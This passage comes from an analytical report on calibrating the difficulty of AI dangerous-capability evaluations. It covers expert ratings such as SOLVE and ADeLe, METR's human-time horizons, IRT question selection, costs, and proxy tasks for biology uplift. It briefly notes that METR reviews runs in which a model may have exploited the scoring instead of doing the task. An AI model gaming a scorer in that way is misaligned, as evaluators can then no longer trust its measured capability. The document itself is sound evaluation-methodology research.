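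The order of the challenges may have exaggerated the trend, because they got steadily harder and some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. With so few experts and so little time, the percentages deserve little weight. The split between the groups is more informative. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more challenges of this kind won't help until researchers know how well they represent real attacks.

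A written rubric doesn't always prevent such splits. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented users with mental health problems. The psychiatrists shared instructions and a calibrated rubric with eight factors, but their ICC was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers typically consider the minimum. On one factor, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was −0.20, meaning they agreed less than chance would predict. They disagreed most about responses about suicide and self-harm.

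The raters differed consistently, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one psychiatrist prioritised safety, another keeping the user engaged and the third cultural context. Jafari and colleagues argue that an average of such scores is a compromise that matches none of these views. The psychiatrists were judging what makes a good response, which depends partly on values, so their disagreement probably overstates how much security experts would disagree about the length of some code. It is more relevant to judgements about how much a capability would help an attacker, where experts also weigh considerations that no rubric has settled.

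### Language models as simulated experts

Few people know both AI and a dangerous field such as cybercrime well, and those who do have little time for workshops. When SaferAI invited twenty experts to a workshop, eleven accepted and seven stayed for the full two hours. In a later paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) therefore explore using language models as additional estimators, after validating the models' results against those of human experts. In their method, estimators also give a most likely value and a confidence interval instead of a single number, so that they can express doubt.

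This kind of validation is straightforward only if the human experts agree. On Frog WAF, a simulated expert that answered 72% would match group A, one that answered 38% would match group B, and one that answered 58% would match the overall average but no individual expert. A researcher who measured only the distance from the average would choose the one that answered 58%. Comparing the reasons as well as the numbers would show how a model had interpreted the question.

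Agreement within a panel of simulated experts can also be misleadingly high. If all the members are copies of one model, they are likely to read an ambiguous question the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that the question was clear. ADeLe's tests hint at this. GPT-4o's average agreement was 0.92 with itself and 0.86 with people, although the two figures come from different samples of questions. Using models from several developers would help only to the extent that those models make different mistakes.

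### What disagreement does to a score

The effect of a disagreement depends on the formula that combines the ratings. In SOLVE+, Irregular's scale for simulated hacking operations, the highest rating dominates a step's score. A step rated 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security scores 3.2. If a second rater gives exploit development 4.0, the step scores 4.1 and moves from "easy" to "medium". If the second rater instead raises operational security by one point, to 2.9, the step scores 3.6 and stays "easy".

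| Exploit development | Operational security | Step score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 | Easy |
| 4.0 | 1.9 | 4.1 | Medium |
| 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.6 | Easy |

Averaging agreement over all the ratings would give these two disagreements equal weight. For SOLVE+, evaluators would learn more from measuring agreement on each step's highest-rated capability or on the final scores.

Random errors don't cancel out in this formula, either. They tend to make operations look harder than they are, because the formula gives high scores much more weight. For example, ten steps that all deserve a score of 2.0 combine to 4.2, leaving orchestration aside. If a rater scores five of them one point too high and the other five one point too low, the average step is still 2.0, but the combined score is 4.7. Averaging several raters' scores for each step before applying the formula reduces this error,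 but averaging their final totals doesn't, because each total already contains it.

If raters overestimate the difficulty of an operation, a model that completes it will look more capable than it is. If the operation resembles a real attack, the same error may lead a developer to conclude wrongly that the attack is still far beyond its model.

### Do the remedies work?

Defenders of expert ratings propose narrower questions, example tasks and review by colleagues. Narrower questions should help when errors are independent. If a capability score is the average of three sub-scores, each with a typical error of one point, independent errors partly cancel and the average has a typical error of about 0.6 points. But a rater who misunderstands the scenario may score all three a point too high, which makes the capability score a point too high.

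This happened when psychiatrists scored eight separate factors. Jafari and colleagues found that the psychiatrists relied more on an overall impression of risk than on the distinctions between factors. SOLVE's questions, such as how much code an attacker can reach, are narrower and more concrete, so raters may find it easier to judge each one separately. To test this, evaluators could check whether a rater's sub-scores nearly always rise and fall together, even on tasks designed to be hard in only one respect.

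Most of the evidence for using example tasks comes from ADeLe's rubrics, which include them. Zhou and colleagues say these examples were very useful to both people and the language models. The agreement figures fit that claim but don't prove it, because the researchers did not report how well people agreed using the same rubrics without examples. Raters may also not fully understand the examples at the top of a scale.

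There is more direct evidence that discussion helps. Murray and colleagues cite earlier research in which discussion under the IDEA protocol made experts' answers more accurate, and discussion in their own workshop seems to have corrected at least one misunderstanding. But the workshop's two groups also moved further apart in their answers, which shows the danger of discussing a question within a single group. Murray and colleagues recommend giving experts more time and a much more detailed description of the scenario, including the target's defences and the attackers' skills. Evaluators could also split an ambiguous question in two, asking separately how hard a task is and how closely it resembles a real attack.

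The colleague who reviews SOLVE+ scores before launch can catch slips and challenge a doubtful score, but a reviewer who has seen a 4 is more likely to accept it than to arrive at a 6 independently. Measuring agreement would require a second person to score the scenario without seeing the first person's ratings. Preferably, the second person would also divide the scenario into steps independently, because the number of steps also affects the total.

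## What calibration costs

A scale needs reference points before its numbers can be interpreted. With expert ratings, specialists do most of the work of setting these points before any AI system runs. Data-driven estimates instead need solvers to attempt the tasks. These can be AI systems, which cost money to run, or skilled people, who usually cost more. Combining the two approaches means paying for both specialists and solvers.

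### Writing the scale and learning the tasks

Irregular's published table for one SOLVE+ sub-capability describes every score from 0 to 10. If the other 20 tables are as long, specialists had to write 231 descriptions in total. ADeLe's 18 rubrics each have three example questions at each of six levels, or 324 in total. Writing a scale takes the same work for ten tasks as for a thousand, so it is easier to justify for a large suite.

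Raters then have to learn the scale. In practice, they judge how complicated a flaw is by comparing it with other challenges, so a new rater needs to know some challenges that colleagues have already scored. Raters must also study each task, its flaws and its intended solution. Irregular lists this requirement as a limit on how many challenges SOLVE can cover. The second rating usually takes more work than the first, because an independent rater has to learn what the challenge's author already knows.

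For SOLVE+, raters score planning and orchestration once per scenario and the other five capabilities at every step. If k of the 21 sub-capabilities belong to planning, a ten-step scenario needs at most

10 × (21 − k) + k = 210 − 9k

judgements. With three for planning, the same number as for intelligence gathering, that makes 183 for one rater and 366 for two.

Many of these would be quick zeros, because Irregular recommends centring each step on one capability, sometimes with operational security as well. The six capabilities average 3.5 sub-capabilities each, so one rater would make about 40 to 75 judgements that need thought, and two raters 80 to 150. At five minutes per judgement, two raters would together spend roughly 6 to 12 hours, plus the time to study the scenario. Timing people would take much longer, since a real operation can take an expert weeks or months. Having a colleague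 review the scores would be quicker than using two raters, but it doesn't measure agreement.

Raters may have to repeat some of this work. Irregular released both systems as version 0.5 and expects the sub-capabilities and criteria of SOLVE+ to change. If only a formula changes, a computer can recalculate the totals from the stored scores, but if a scoring table changes, raters have to rescore every step that uses it. Anyone who has forgotten the scenario must study it again first.

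### Weighting experts by known answers

Evaluators can also calibrate the raters. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that gives experts more weight if they do well on test questions whose answers the organizers know and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives low, middle and high values. The correct answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value half the time and above the high value 5% of the time.

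Over 20 questions, an expert with accurate ranges should have about 1 answer below the low value, 9 between low and middle, 9 between middle and high, and 1 above the high value. Cooke's method measures the mismatch with

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the observed share in each of the four groups and pᵢ is the expected share. It then uses a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find how often an expert with accurate ranges would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. An expert with counts of 1, 10, 8 and 1 scores 0.97. An overconfident expert with counts of 3, 7, 7 and 3 scores only 0.10.

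A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could always play safe by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the accuracy score is below a chosen cut-off. If the two experts above gave equally narrow ranges and both passed the cut-off, the first would get about 90% of the weight.

Most of the effort in calibration goes into the test questions, which have to resemble the real ones and have answers the experts can't look up. Some could come from competition records. For example, evaluators could ask experts how many of the 2,073 teams registered for DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian hacking competition, solved a given challenge. However, the competition's organizers publish many statistics, which experts could look up, and Irregular had to ask them for the more detailed ones. For private tasks, evaluators would have to run the experiments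 that expert ratings were meant to avoid.

The method also needs questions with measurable answers. A SOLVE score of 7 has no true value to check, so experts would have to predict something else, such as a solve count. The question in SaferAI's workshop was how much a model would help a criminal group write malware. No organizer knows the answer, and an expert who predicts solve counts well may be poor at predicting what criminals can do. Test questions also take time, and twenty of them at three minutes each would have taken up half of that two-hour workshop.

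### Paying for results

Calibrating a suite of 100 tasks by running each of 10 AI systems 5 times on every task takes 5,000 runs, or 50 per task. If a system's true success rate on a task is p, the typical error in its estimated rate after n independent attempts is √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Attempts per system and task | Typical error if the true rate is 50% | Chance of seeing no success if the true rate is 10% | Runs for the suite |
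|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 90% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 22 points | 59% | 5,000 |
| 20 | 11 points | 12% | 20,000 |
| 80 | 6 points | 0.02% | 80,000 |

Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Five attempts are far too few to test a 10% threshold on a single task, because a system that succeeds one time in ten will usually fail all five.

Evaluators can use fewer runs by giving some tasks more attempts than others. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts are most useful on the mixed tasks, although a model that fails a task a few times in a row may still have a 10% success rate on it.

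The cost of a run varies enormously. Ge and colleagues put the cost of running one agent on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. That is at most $1 per run, or $5,000 for 5,000 runs. The Decoder describes a METR project in which each AI agent could spend up to $10,000. At that limit, 5,000 runs would cost $50 million.

Runs also take staff time. METR runs each model six times on each task, for a total of about 1,000 runs per model. These runs should finish in about a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and several people review runs in which the model may have exploited the scoring instead of doing the task.

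When evaluators change a task, they have to collect new results, because results on the old version don't measure performance on the new one. METR changed the definitions of 40 existing tasks in its January 2026 update. It re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because evaluators can't rerun a model that is no longer available.

### The shortage of timed people

Human completion times are more expensive to collect. METR's contractors are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour when it estimated the cost of human work for the project that The Decoder describes. At that rate, three successful attempts at a two-hour task cost $900, and three at an eight-hour task cost $3,600. If half of all attempts fail, and failed attempts take as long as successful ones, these costs double.

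AI runs can be much cheaper than people. Redwood Research found that time horizons kept doubling about every three months even when AI spending on each task was capped at 1/32 of the human cost. For an eight-hour task at $150 an hour, the cap would be $37.50. But a cap that preserves the trend may still lower an individual system's horizon, and a determined attacker might spend more. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the hourly cost of the most capable systems is rising exponentially, which would shrink AI's cost advantage, but Redwood Research disputes his argument.

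METR's January 2026 suite had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 6 of 14 in the earlier suite. METR used estimated times for the other 26 long tasks in the January suite, so a method based on measurement again relied partly on expert judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also groups tasks by estimated human hours when it reports how often agents complete its researchers' work.

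Part of the reason is how METR collected the times. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains that people could drop tasks they were making no progress on, and that METR mostly stopped them at eight hours. The shortage may get worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite.

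METR's analysis treats each human time as exact. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the times, which widened the confidence intervals for systems' horizons by 14%. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 8 hours could really be 3.5 or 18 hours.

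The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Rough human times may therefore be good enough for tracking the trend, but they are a weak basis for deciding whether a system has crossed a threshold set in hours. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could be wrong as well, but this possible bias remains untested.

### Recording cost instead of time

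It is also getting hard to find people who will do a long software task without AI help. One proposal is to let them use AI and record the combined cost of human and AI labour. If a programmer works for three hours at $150 an hour and spends $200 on an AI agent, the task costs $650. This measure can cover work by several people, and it gives more weight to an expert's hour than to a beginner's.

OpenAI's figures suggest that counting only human time can miss most of the cost. In October 2026, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, twice the $1,200 that eight hours of human work would cost at $150 an hour. But that usage had risen 62% in a month, so the amount of AI people use for a task can change quickly.

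AI prices change too. If the price of the programmer's agent halved, the same work would cost $550, although the task would be no easier. Evaluators could limit this problem by keeping separate suites for different dates, each using costs from its date, but then they couldn't compare the suites directly.

Cost figures can also depend on expert estimates. For the project in The Decoder's report to speed up the training of a small language model, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR calls this figure very uncertain.

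### Choosing the most useful questions

Adaptive item selection reduces the number of tasks that each new system has to attempt. In IRT, the information that a task gives about a system's ability is

a²P(1 − P)

where a is the task's discrimination and P is the system's chance of success. With a discrimination of 1, a task that the system has an even chance of solving gives 0.25 units of information, and one that it solves 95% of the time gives 0.05. About five of the easy tasks are therefore worth one of the others. The typical error in the ability estimate is at best 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so 16 well-matched tasks can bring it down to 0.5 points, while 16 easy ones leave it at about 1.1.

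Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, extended this idea to several abilities at once. They collected 65 language models' answers to 109,564 questions in 163 sets. They fitted an IRT model to the answers of 55 models and tested the method on the other 10, repeating this with 20 random splits. After each answer, the method chose the question that should most improve its predictions. It then predicted a new model's average scores on 112 sets that the model hadn't attempted. The mean error was less than 7 percentage points after 16 questions and less than 6 after 128.

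For GPT-4o, a typical question about errors in tables used 60 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as one about world religions. When the researchers chose questions by how much information they gave per expected token, the total needed to reach a 7% error fell by about 85%, from 141,000 tokens to 22,000. Choosing questions only by how few tokens they used worked poorly.

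The calibration itself was expensive because the 55 models first had to answer every question, about 6 million answers in all. These models also answered the questions in the 112 sets, so those questions were new only to the models under test. Most of the evidence comes from models that don't reason at length before answering, because Krumdick and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis.

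In the invented suite, a full test of one more system takes 500 runs. If 16 tasks were enough, it would take 80, a saving of 420. If the evaluators ran the original ten systems only to calibrate the tasks, they would have to test about 12 more systems to save as many runs as the 5,000 they used for calibration. If they needed those ten results anyway, they would save runs overall from the next system onwards.

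### Letting a language model apply the rubric

Language models can do much of the rating. GPT-4o produced the 289,944 ratings in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. At one minute per rating, the same work would have taken a person more than 4,800 hours and cost about $725,000 at METR's assumed rate. Human raters made only 2,700 individual ratings to check the scales, though they also spent time discussing disagreements.

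ADeLe's predictor, which uses these ratings, trains in seconds, while fine-tuning a language model to make the same predictions took 300 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialized chip). At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, avoiding the fine-tuning would save only $900, less than the cost of a day of an expert's time. The larger saving is in the human ratings. Testing a new system can also be cheaper, because a small sample of ADeLe's questions gives similar results to the full set.

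Hacking tasks would be harder to rate this way because the language model would need the intended solution as well as the task, and evaluators have to keep both private. METR, for instance, requires companies that host open models for its tests to keep no copy of the data.

### Few tasks or many, one system or many

The table compares the cost of calibrating one task, using METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour and invented amounts of work. Running the system under test is an additional cost in all three approaches.

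| Source of the difficulty estimate | Work per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Two expert ratings | Two people for 2 hours each | $600 |
| AI results, short task | 50 runs at $1 | $50 |
| AI results, long task | 50 runs at $100 | $5,000 |
| Human times, two-hour task | Three successful attempts | $900 |
| Human times, eight-hour task | Three successful attempts | $3,600 |

On these assumptions, AI results are cheaper than expert ratings when a run costs less than $12. AI results are a good choice for a large suite of short tasks that evaluators will use on many systems, especially if other researchers have already published results. Expert ratings are cheaper when evaluators have a few long, private tasks and one new system to test.

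The combined approach costs the most to start, because it needs a rubric, ratings and enough results to fit the weights. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the weights of 15 features reliably. Once evaluators have the weights, each additional similar task needs only feature scores, which a language model may be able to supply for much less than $600. A developer who keeps replacing old tasks with similar new ones gains the most from this, if the old weights still predict success on the new tasks.

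## Do the features predict success on new tasks?

Rating a new task is worthwhile only if the ratings help predict which people or models will solve it. Irregular and ADeLe's designers have both tested whether they do, though neither used a dangerous-capability evaluation. Irregular compared its scores with the results of a human hacking competition, and ADeLe's designers predicted how language models would answer text questions.

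### SOLVE and a hacking competition

Irregular scored 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023. It chose them to span a wide range of difficulty and four subjects: attacks on running programs, reverse engineering, websites and cryptography. All 16 were open from the start of the 48-hour competition, so teams had the same amount of time to work on each. Irregular then fitted a straight line relating the SOLVE scores to each of three other measures, using logarithms for solve counts and times.

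| Measure compared with SOLVE | R² | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of teams that solved the challenge | 0.83 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| First-solve time | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.90 |
| Challenge authors' label, from beginner to hard | 0.79 | 0.49 to 0.92 |

The intervals are not Irregular's, but anyone can estimate them from R² and the number of challenges. For the solve counts, the correlation r is √0.83, or 0.91. The transformation

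z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

gives 1.53, with a typical error of 1/√(16 − 3) = 0.28. The 95% interval for z therefore runs from 0.99 to 2.08, which corresponds to an R² between 0.57 and 0.94. SOLVE clearly tracks difficulty for these teams, but 16 challenges can't show whether it does so moderately well or almost perfectly.

As with the ICC, a wide range of tasks raises R². If SOLVE made errors of the same size on challenges whose scores varied half as much, R² would fall from 0.83 to about 0.55. Evaluators ranking several hard challenges near a capability threshold should expect an R² closer to 0.55.

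The two human measures, solve counts and first-solve times, have an R² of 0.88 with each other, and Irregular doesn't expect any predictor to do better than that. The true limit may be slightly higher. If both measures contain equal amounts of independent noise, a perfect difficulty score would have an R² of √0.88, or about 0.94, with each. SOLVE's result for solve counts is not far below either limit.

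Irregular names three of the 16 challenges as clear outliers and attributes them partly to the current version of SOLVE. It also had to adapt the method for reverse-engineering challenges, in which solvers work out what a program does. These don't require finding a flaw, so Irregular gave them zero for vulnerability discovery, which sometimes produced odd scores. One challenge went unsolved, and Irregular entered its first-solve time as 48 hours. In such a small sample, one extreme value can noticeably change the fitted line.

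The authors' labels are a lower-effort alternative to SOLVE, and Irregular describes the two as comparable. Irregular reports how well SOLVE matches the labels, but not how well the labels match the results. The published correlations are consistent with an R² between labels and solve counts anywhere from 0.39 to almost 1, so they can't show whether SOLVE or the labels predict better. Irregular also doesn't report whether the raters had already seen the labels or the results, which could have influenced their scores.

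The comparison also can't show whether SOLVE scores are comparable across competitions, which Irregular intended them to be. Testing that would require at least two competitions, preferably with some of the same teams.

All the solvers were people, so the results don't show that SOLVE predicts what AI systems can do. The results also don't test SOLVE's bands for newcomers, experienced researchers and experts, because solve counts don't show how skilled each successful team was. Irregular recommends extensive comparisons with people of different backgrounds and levels of expertise.

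### ADeLe on unseen tasks and benchmarks

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports a much larger test of ADeLe, with 15 language models as the solvers, the newest from January 2025. The weakest, Babbage-002, answered 10% of the 16,108 questions correctly, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, answered 84%. For each model, the researchers trained a random forest to predict whether it would answer a question correctly from the question's 18 demand ratings and the score for how hard the answer is to guess.

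They compared this predictor with two that used the text of the questions instead of ratings. One was a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. The other was a random forest that used averaged word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent individual words.

The researchers tested the predictor in three ways. In the easiest test, they held out a random tenth of the questions at a time, so the predictor had usually seen similar questions from the same task. They then held out whole tasks (the battery has 63) and finally whole benchmarks (it has 20). The table gives the average AUROC, with the calibration error in percentage points in brackets. These averages give more weight to stronger models.

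| Predictor | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.839 (1.1) | 0.810 (2.2) | 0.747 (3.7) |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840 (4.3) | 0.788 (7.5) | 0.692 (12.1) |
| Embeddings | 0.805 (3.2) | 0.740 (4.7) | 0.480 (11.4) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned model did. They did better than the model on unseen tasks, and by a wider margin on unseen benchmarks. Even there, they ranked a success above a failure about three times in four. In Ge and colleagues' study of coding agents, rubric features did about as well on unseen benchmarks.

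Zhou and colleagues think the text-based predictors relied more on patterns that happened to correlate with success on the training questions. For example, a word might be common in an easy benchmark without making a question easy, whereas a high demand for logical reasoning should make any question harder.

The embeddings did slightly worse than chance on unseen benchmarks. The test itself may be part of the reason. When researchers leave out an easy benchmark, the remaining questions are harder on average, so a predictor with little other information will predict too low a success rate for the easy benchmark. It will likewise predict too high a rate for a hard one. If the predictions are then pooled, questions from hard benchmarks can rank as more likely to be solved than questions from easy ones.

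Success was harder to predict for the stronger reasoning models. For o1, the AUROC of predictions from the rated demands fell from 0.811 on unseen tasks to 0.710 on unseen benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.852 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to a shortage of very hard questions. A predictor can't learn where a model starts to fail if the model rarely fails. They also note that benchmarks often combine demands differently, so the benchmarks used for training may contain few examples like those in the unseen one.

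The low calibration errors are encouraging, but they are averages over all questions, whereas a capability level based on a 10% success rate depends on the predictions around 10%. In the supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a calibration plot for familiar tasks shows that o1's predicted chance of success was below 10% on only 2 of the 16,108 questions. Two questions are too few to tell whether such predictions are accurate, and they barely affect the average.

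These were ordinary text benchmarks, including law school admission tests, mathematics competitions and questions about dates. A long hacking operation differs from them far more than they differ from each other. The fall from 0.839 to 0.747 therefore shows that predictions get worse as tasks become less familiar. It doesn't show how much worse they would be for a hacking operation.

### How much do detailed ratings add?

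Zhou and colleagues tested whether a single overall rating could replace the 18 scales. They asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, with no rubric, and trained predictors on that rating alone. They also tried smaller sets of ADeLe's features. The table gives the average AUROC for each.

| Features | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
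| The 6 most important | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| All except atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Only atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

The supplement appears to swap the captions for the single rating's two harder tests, so the table follows the ADeLe scores given in the captions for comparison.

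The detailed ratings did better than a single overall rating in every test, but their lead shrank from 0.110 on familiar tasks to 0.048 on unseen benchmarks. On the unseen benchmarks, the single rating slightly beat the fine-tuned language model, 0.699 to 0.692. A written rubric for overall difficulty made the single rating less predictive, reducing its result on familiar tasks from 0.729 to 0.704. A rubric can help people agree on what a score means without making the score more predictive.

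Much of the predictive power came from features that have little to do with the required skill. A predictor using only atypicality, volume and guessability reached 0.742 on familiar tasks. Many of the questions are multiple-choice, so knowing how easily a model could guess the answer helps a lot. This would help little with hacking challenges, where nobody can guess a long random flag. But removing all three features from the full predictor lowered its score on familiar tasks by only 0.012, because the other ratings contain much of the same information.

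Six features predicted success on unseen benchmarks almost as well as 19 did, which matters to evaluators who have too few results to estimate many weights. However, the researchers chose the six by their importance in the same battery, so a new battery might need a different set. The most important features also varied between model families. Knowledge of natural science ranked fourth for the DeepSeek models but was not in the top ten for OpenAI's or Meta's. Logical reasoning ranked second for Meta's models and fifth for OpenAI's, but was not in the top ten for DeepSeek's.

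A random forest can also learn how demands combine, for example that a long question is a problem only if it requires careful reasoning. Logistic regression adds up weighted demands, as the linear logistic test model does. When the researchers used it instead of the random forest, the average AUROC on unseen benchmarks fell from 0.747 to 0.710, and the AUROC for o1 fell from 0.710 to 0.607.

### Predicting directly from a capability profile

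Evaluators would like to compare a system's measured abilities with a task's demands and read off its chance of success, without training another predictor. Zhou and colleagues tried a formula for this. For each of the 18 demands, it puts the difference between the system's ability aᵢ and the question's demand dᵢ into the standard logistic curve σ. It then combines the results:

S = [(σ(a₁ − d₁)ʳ + … + σ(a₁₈ − d₁₈)ʳ + gʳ) / 19]^(1/r)

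Here S is the predicted chance of success, and g measures how easy the answer is to guess, from 0 to 1. The number r controls how much a strength can make up for a weakness. With r = 1, the formula takes an ordinary average. As r approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which gives low values more influence.

In a simplified example, a question has only two demands and guessing plays no part. The system's ability is two levels above one demand and two levels below the other, so the logistic curve gives it an 88% chance of meeting the first and a 12% chance of meeting the second. The predicted chance of success on the question is 50% with an ordinary average, 32% with the geometric mean, and 37% with r = 0.25.

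The researchers got the best ranking with r = 0.25, which gave an average AUROC of 0.757. This is fairly good for a formula with no trained weights, although the abilities came from the same battery of questions. But the average calibration error was 10.6 percentage points. A profile can therefore help evaluators judge which tasks a system is more likely to solve, but they need a trained predictor or real attempts to estimate the success rate.

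### Does human time leave anything out?

METR uses a single measured feature, the time a skilled person needs. Expert ratings would add nothing if time already explained everything predictable about a task's difficulty. In that case, time would be a sufficient feature, and

difficulty = f(human time) + noise

where f is some increasing function and no other feature of the task predicts the noise. Among tasks of the same length, it wouldn't matter which ones evaluators chose.

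METR's own ratings suggest that a task's length is not enough to predict whether AI systems will succeed at it. Realistic tasks rarely have automatic scoring, and they often involve other people, limited resources, changing conditions and a need for high reliability. METR rated the longer tasks in its original suite on 16 properties of this kind and added up the ratings to get a "messiness" score. AI systems did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. They improved over time at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks, so messiness seems to have affected how well they did more than how fast they improved.

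This matters because tidy tasks are easier to turn into tests. Suppose a system solves 60% of tidy two-hour tasks and 30% of messy ones. If 80% of the two-hour tasks in a suite are tidy, the system solves 54% of them, and its time horizon appears longer than two hours. If only 30% of real two-hour tasks are tidy, it would solve 39% of those, and its real horizon would be shorter than two hours. Adding more tasks to the suite in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

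METR's tasks also cover only the lower half of the messiness scale, with an average score of 3.2 out of 16 and none above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A weight fitted to the existing tasks would have to be extrapolated to such work, with no results to show whether each extra point of messiness has the same effect above 8.

The same limitation makes it hard to prove that any feature is sufficient. If every task in a suite is tidy, messiness can't improve the predictions, and human time will look sufficient. Researchers need tasks that vary in the suspected feature but take people about the same time. They can then fit one predictor with human time alone and another that adds the feature's rating, and compare the two on tasks left out of the fit.

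A feature can be easy to measure and still predict difficulty poorly. SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, records what clients paid for each job. This price is easy to understand and available before any AI system attempts the job, but it was only weakly related to difficulty.

Researchers can record several features for each task, such as human time, cost, market price and how much help an AI system needed from a person. They can test which of these predict success, then look for a common trait among the tasks with the largest prediction errors. But a combination of eight features is harder to understand than a number of hours, because evaluators have some idea how many real jobs take a day and much less idea how common a particular combination of eight scores is. With few tasks, a model that uses more features may also fit chance patterns and make worse predictions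 for new tasks.

### How well teachers judge difficulty

Educational testers have long relied on expert estimates of difficulty. In the Angoff method of setting a pass mark, judges imagine candidates who are only just good enough to pass and estimate what share of them would answer each question correctly. The sum of these estimates is the pass mark. If the estimates are all 10 percentage points too low on a 50-question test, the pass mark will be 5 questions too low.

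Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty*, tested whether judges can make these estimates by asking 26 teachers to predict how their own students would do on each question of a district science test. The teachers' predictions weren't very accurate for their students as a whole, and were even less accurate for the borderline students.

The teachers knew the students, taught the subject and had seen many similar tests. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities lack these advantages. They face a version of the borderline question when they ask whether a model would let someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. They have to imagine both the person and the effect of the model's help, usually without having observed a comparable attempt.

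Participants in the study estimated success rates, whereas SOLVE and ADeLe use scores for narrower properties of a task, such as the length of its code. People may judge those properties more accurately than success rates, and a fitted predictor can then convert the scores into success rates. This is a reason to prefer the combined approach, but that approach works only if evaluators have results from the kind of solver they care about.

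### From safe tasks to dangerous ones

Evaluators can't collect results for the most dangerous tasks, so they have to predict them from results on safe proxy tasks. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to check such predictions. They would describe the proxy tasks and the dangerous target tasks by the same features, then use an index to measure how far apart any two tasks are in that feature space.

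Researchers would first test whether performance on a proxy task predicts performance on other safe tasks within a set distance of it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example standard, an R² above 0.25 on tasks left out of the fit. Only a proxy that met the standard could support claims about dangerous tasks that are less similar to it.

An R² of 0.25 is a modest requirement, because it reduces the typical prediction error by only 13% compared with guessing the average success rate (√(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.87). If that guess is typically off by 20 percentage points, the proxy's predictions would still be off by about 17. This could justify further study of a proxy task, but it would be weak support for a decision to release a model.

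Even this standard requires a fair number of tasks. By the same calculation as for SOLVE, researchers would need to observe an R² of about 0.64 with 16 tasks, or about 0.40 with 100, for the lower end of the 95% interval to reach 0.25.

The final step remains an extrapolation. ADeLe's predictions were worse on unseen benchmarks than on unseen tasks, even though all of these were text questions. A dangerous task may also require something that none of the proxies require, such as steady hands in a laboratory. ADeLe's current scales do not cover manual skill, so two tasks can have similar ratings even if one is much harder because of the manual skill it requires.

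Trials with people can supply some of the missing results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or only the internet. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic material. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference well within chance. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but this could also have been due to chance.

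Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it. For the complete workflow in this trial, uplift was about 0.8. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 2.8, because so few people finished. But it still excludes the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect a safety study should be able to detect. The result applies only to models from mid-2025 and to that workflow.

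A trial like this could also test expert ratings. Before it began, experts would score each laboratory task for the knowledge, number of steps and manual skill it requires, and researchers would use the scores to predict success rates. Five tasks would be far too few, however, because R² would have to reach about 0.77 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Researchers would need to combine several trials and use the same scales in all of them.

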